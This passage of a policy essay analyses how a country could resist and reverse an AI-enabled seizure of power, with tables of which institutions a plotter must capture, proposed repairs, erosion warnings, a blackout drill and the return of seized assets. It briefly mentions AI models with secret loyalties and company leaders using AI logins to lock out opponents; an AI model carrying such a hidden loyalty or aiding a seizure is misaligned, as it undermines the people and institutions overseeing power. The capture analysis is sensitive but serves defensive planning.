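| Computing power | Hosts the regions' software | Needed to start any machine | Diesel for four days | Company engineers | Government can requisition it |
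| AI models | Holds the only copies | Needed to open any account | Same as computing power | Company engineers | Company can end the contract |
| Armed forces and police | Stores orders and rosters | Confirms who sent an order | Generators for two weeks | Officers | Head of government appoints commanders |
| Money | Runs the payroll | Admits payroll clerks | Banks have limited backup | Treasury officials | Treasury obeys the head of government |
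| Communications | Runs email and messaging | Admits every user | Phone masts last a few hours | Carriers' engineers | A minister can order a shutdown |
| Human expertise | Stores manuals and contact lists | Opens control rooms | Control rooms last two days | Operators | Government can order strikers back |

The country has three routes to reversal:

- a *general strike*, which needs the union federation and wages for the strikers
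- *enforcement of a court order*, which needs the constitutional court and police who will obey it while the army stays out
- *regional government*, which needs at least three free regions, working computers and wages for their staff

All three routes need the login system, so capturing the AI company blocks them all. For a foreign state that starts with no control over anyone in the country, the smallest cut set is therefore the AI company alone. The next smallest sets pair the treasury with either the court or the national police chief.

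Suppose the legislature can afford one of two repairs, each costing $40 million over five years. *Independent servers* would give the unions, courts, police, treasury and regions their own logins and copies of essential software. The regions would also get 500 chips and a downloaded model. *Independent money and police* would spend a net $30 million to keep six months' wages with three custodians abroad, and $10 million on control rooms for five regional police forces, whose commanders the regional parliaments would appoint.

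The table shows how many others each controller must capture to defeat all three routes. The head of government already commands the treasury and the national police chief, and the company leader already has the cloud and the login system. Any one foreign custodian can start paying wages alone.

| Controller | No repair | Independent servers | Independent money and police | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
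| Foreign state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Head of government | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| AI company leader | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Head of government and company leader together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Which repair is better depends on who has control. If a head of government can stop everyone's pay and replace the police chief, the country needs independent money and police, because independent servers won't help. But independent money and police won't help against a company leader who can lock out everyone who would use them. If the two leaders work together, which nonplus ranks among the most likely routes to extreme concentration, the country needs both repairs before either helps. The two leaders would then have to capture the court and all three foreign custodians.

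A country that can make only one repair should probably start with money and police, because a head of government is the most likely controller. It should then avoid changes that would undo the benefit. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government to do so. In this country, nationalising the AI company would give the head of government the login system and reduce the 1 in the table to 0.

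These counts weight every capture equally, but arresting judges in one building is much easier than controlling three foreign banks. They also hold only for the first four days. If the head of government controls the grid company and cuts off the regions' power, the regional route fails when the diesel runs out. He then needs to capture only the union federation and the court, even with both repairs in place. More diesel may be the cheapest improvement left. The number of captures he needs also falls to two if all three custodians obey the same foreign government, because persuading that government counts as one capture.

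### What to start now and what can wait

Planners should compare how long an asset takes to build with how much warning they expect. With six months' warning, a country could buy radios, satellite terminals and a few dozen chips, and it could download a model in a day. But it could not train a grid operator, which takes three years, or build a corps of officers appointed by different authorities. Large data centres and constitutional amendments also usually take years. Planners should therefore start the slow projects first, even if they seem less urgent.

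After a seizure, the order of priorities is different. Communications and armed forces matter within hours, because soldiers and officials are deciding whom to obey. Network defence may be just as urgent if the controller has strong AI. Skilled staff matter at the first serious fault, and money matters by the first missed payday. AI for routine office work can often wait a few weeks while people use paper.

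Foreign helpers also need instructions in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 successful and failed coups since 1950 and notes that policymakers often have to act before the outcome is clear. The contracts with custodian banks should therefore be among the first things the country signs.

With $1 million and one month, the example country should store a tested model on disks in several places, hand out radios, print the public keys and have governors and hospital directors exchange codes. These steps don't replace the slow projects, but skipping them would be hard to justify.

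### Safeguards that a leader can remove

The people most able to seize power can often repeal the rules meant to stop them. A head of government with a parliamentary majority can abolish a requirement for a second signature on payments, and a company leader can rewrite the company's policy on who gets its models.

Forethought suggests that many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act only if they happened to find power within reach, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. This seems plausible for a company leader who has never planned a coup, but less so for a head of government who has spent years replacing judges.

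A statute is the quickest remedy, but an ordinary majority can repeal it. After Poland's Law and Justice party won its first majority in 2015, it lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges and replaced 40% of them with allies (Carothers and Carrier, *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding*, 2025).

*Constitutional protection* usually requires a larger majority, but an electoral system can produce one from modest support. In Hungary's 2022 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the vote (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). A constitution could instead require two successive parliaments to approve an amendment, with an election in between. This would prevent sudden changes but delay the repair of a bad constitution by years.

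*Divided appointments* prevent one person from choosing everyone who guards an asset. Staggered terms alone only delay one person from appointing a majority. If a board has nine members who serve nine years each and one leaves every year, a head of government appoints four of them in a four-year term and a fifth within a year of starting a second term. The opposition, the courts or the regions should therefore choose some of the members. However, divided appointments can cause deadlock, which a controller can use as an excuse to bypass the board.

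*Custody abroad* puts an asset beyond the reach of domestic law and police. It works for money, backup files and cryptographic keys but not for nurses or power stations, and it gives a foreign government leverage over the country.

*Contracts* bind both sides, and Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But it can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did within months of its dispute with Anthropic. Contracts also expire, so a controller can wait until they do.

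Each asset should have at least two of these remedies, since they fail for different reasons. The wage reserve could be held abroad under a contract that names who may withdraw it, while a constitutional clause bars the government from ordering its return. Often the best backup is to possess the asset directly, as with a downloaded model.

### Signs of erosion

A safeguard can disappear without anyone repealing it. South Korea's plan for a backup centre for the Daejeon systems had stalled for 13 years, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Construction finished in May 2023, but the government left 25.1 billion won ($17.9 million) for equipment unspent in 2024 and allocated only 1.6 billion won in 2025. Comparing the budget with the spending could have revealed the problem before the fire. A week after the fire, engineers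 had restored only 110 of the 647 systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*, and had given up on the officials' shared drive, which had no backup.

| Asset | Sign of erosion | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A sole-supplier contract, or an unspent backup budget | Lower costs |
| AI models | Nobody has tested the stored copy in six months | Hosted models are better |
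| Armed forces | The government merges commands or removes commanders early | Efficiency, poor performance |
| Money | The treasury waives second signatures or brings reserves home | Urgent spending, better returns |
| Communications | A minister extends a shutdown without a judge, or one carrier buys another | Public safety, lower prices |
| Human expertise | A manual exercise lapses, or qualified staff fall below the minimum | Staff are too busy |

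Some signs of erosion are easier to spot than others. Carothers and Carrier recount that the heads of Brazil's army, navy and air force all resigned in 2021 over President Jair Bolsonaro's efforts to control the military. Other signs take investigation to find, and Longview Philanthropy wants to fund outside analysts who would track secret agreements or pressure between governments and AI companies, changes in how critical government functions use AI, and changes in the companies' internal policies. It also suggests an independent registry of model fingerprints.

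A single sign usually means little. If each of the six rows has a 10% chance of showing a sign for innocent reasons in a given year, independently of the others, there is a 47% chance of at least one sign and only a 1.6% chance of three or more. Three in one year should therefore trigger a public hearing. The main exception is a common cause, such as a budget cut, which could produce all six signs without any plot. The hearing would still be worthwhile, because the country would be less protected whatever the cause.

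The national auditor should publish the list every year. If the head of government can dismiss the auditor, that power should be the first item on the list.

### A five-day drill

Blackout exercises are a good model for testing several assets together. From 1 to 7 November 2018, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran one on Plum Island, off Long Island, where it could separate part of the electricity network from the wider grid. Defense One (2018) describes the scenario as a weeks-long blackout caused by a cyberattack. Participants had to bring power to a critical site one substation at a time, and CyberScoop reports that the attacks continued while they worked. The organiser, Walter Weiss, told E&E News (*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*) that he made the exercise as painful as possible to find the limits of the tools being tested.

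Two results matter for a reversal. According to Landis+Gyr, a maker of electricity meters, researchers lost a day investigating an anomaly they mistook for an attack. The crews also stopped trusting their computers and restored power by sending people to the switches, as the Ukrainian companies had done in 2015. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the exercise has since become a training programme for utilities, sponsored by the US Department of Energy.

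American military bases run a more realistic version of part of this test. According to EIS Council, they disconnect from the commercial grid, restart their own power systems, check that critical work can continue and then reconnect. The Iberian blackout suggests why the restart matters, since a generator that has only run alongside a working grid may not start alone. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, makes recommendations on restart capability and testing.

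The example country could combine these methods in a five-day drill in one region. A three-day drill would be cheaper but would not show what happens when a four-day supply of diesel runs out. The region should use duplicate office systems, one waterworks, one data centre and a hospital's administrative building, but no wards with patients, and should be ready to restore normal supplies.

At six on the first morning, referees cut off the participants' access to the company's cloud and login accounts and shut off mains power to the test sites. They send home the governor and a randomly chosen third of the 500 participants, as if the controller had arrested or frightened them. Over the next few days, they send a forged video of the governor, plant one real fault and one harmless anomaly in the control systems, and issue both lawful and unlawful orders.

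| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 80% of participants get the genuine message within two hours | Fewer get it, or more than 2% obey the forgery |
| Power | All test sites restart within 12 hours | Any site needs the mains or the controller's staff |
| Control systems | Crews fix the real fault within six hours | They take longer, or the harmless anomaly stops work for more than two hours |
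| Local AI | It runs for five days without the internet or the vendor | It stops or asks for outside permission |
| Money | 95% of 300 volunteers can spend a payment from abroad by day three | Fewer can, or the payment passes through the treasury |
| Orders | Staff refuse every clearly unlawful order and carry out the lawful ones | They obey an unlawful order or refuse a lawful one |

Portugal needed twelve hours to restore its whole grid, according to Digital Substation, so a few sites should be able to recover within the twelve-hour threshold. The other thresholds are judgments, and the region should tighten them as it improves. If the region fails any row, it fails the drill and should repair the weakness and repeat that test within three months.

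At $4,000 a month each, the participants' wages for five days come to about $460,000. Equipment and referees might double that.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. Clerks who refuse an order in a drill risk nothing, so the drill probably overstates how many would refuse in a real seizure. It can still show whether clerks know which orders are unlawful. The drill also produces a list of weaknesses that plotters could use. The auditor could publish which rows passed and give the details only to the repair teams and to committee members from all the main parties. The auditor should also choose the dates, so that the head of government cannot keep postponing the drill.

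### Giving the assets back

People who reverse a power grab may keep the assets they take from the controller, including computing power, surveillance records and perhaps an army of obedient machines. They would have a respectable reason to do so for a while, because the controller's allies might try again.

No country has had to reverse an AI-enabled power grab, but several have voted out leaders who weakened democracy. Carothers and Carrier studied Poland, Brazil, Zambia and Senegal and warn of "illiberal slippage", in which new leaders who promised to restore democracy drift into similar habits. The danger is greater because these new leaders inherit their predecessors' enlarged powers.

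Hungary now faces this problem. In April 2026, Péter Magyar's party Tisza ended sixteen years of Fidesz government, winning 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, according to South China Morning Post's *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs* (2026). The limit also binds Magyar, but because it applies retroactively, in practice it bars Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. In July, with Fidesz boycotting, parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment that lets it remove a president who refuses to promulgate such amendments, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). The amendment also makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70.

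The court's president was already 70. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) agrees that the government has a mandate to reverse Fidesz's packing of institutions, but objects that the public had five days to comment on the draft and that the retirement rule resembles one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. Daily Maverick's *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president* (2026) reports that two Hungarian rights groups also criticised the draft. Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026) reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, is due to answer questions from both the president and the government at its meeting on 11 and 12 December.

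Magyar's supporters make a strong argument that the old leader's appointees, if left in place, can block the repairs voters asked for, and that a slow, scrupulous process gives them time to do it. The argument would be stronger after an armed seizure. But it would also justify almost anything the new government wanted to do, so the limits on that government have to be in law before anyone knows who will need them.

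The country should keep a register of who owns each important asset, with copies in the regions and abroad, so that nobody can later claim a regional data centre was always national property. Trustees chosen by the courts, the regions and the main parties should hold any recovered chips, weapons and accounts, and the new head of government should be allowed to use only what the emergency requires. The interim leader should be barred from the next election, which would discourage some good candidates but also remove a motive for delay.

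Some assets should not go back to their old holders. A model with a secret loyalty should go to investigators, and an AI company whose leader organised the seizure should probably get new owners under a court's supervision.

Emergency control should end after 90 days. Extending it should require more than a two-thirds vote, because Tisza and Fidesz have each held that share of seats with 54% of the vote. An extension should also need the consent of half the members outside the governing parties. Engineers can build the same deadline into the cryptographic keys for recovered weapons and computers, so that the government's keys stop working on day 91 unless the trustees renew them. The government would then have to ask publicly to keep the assets.
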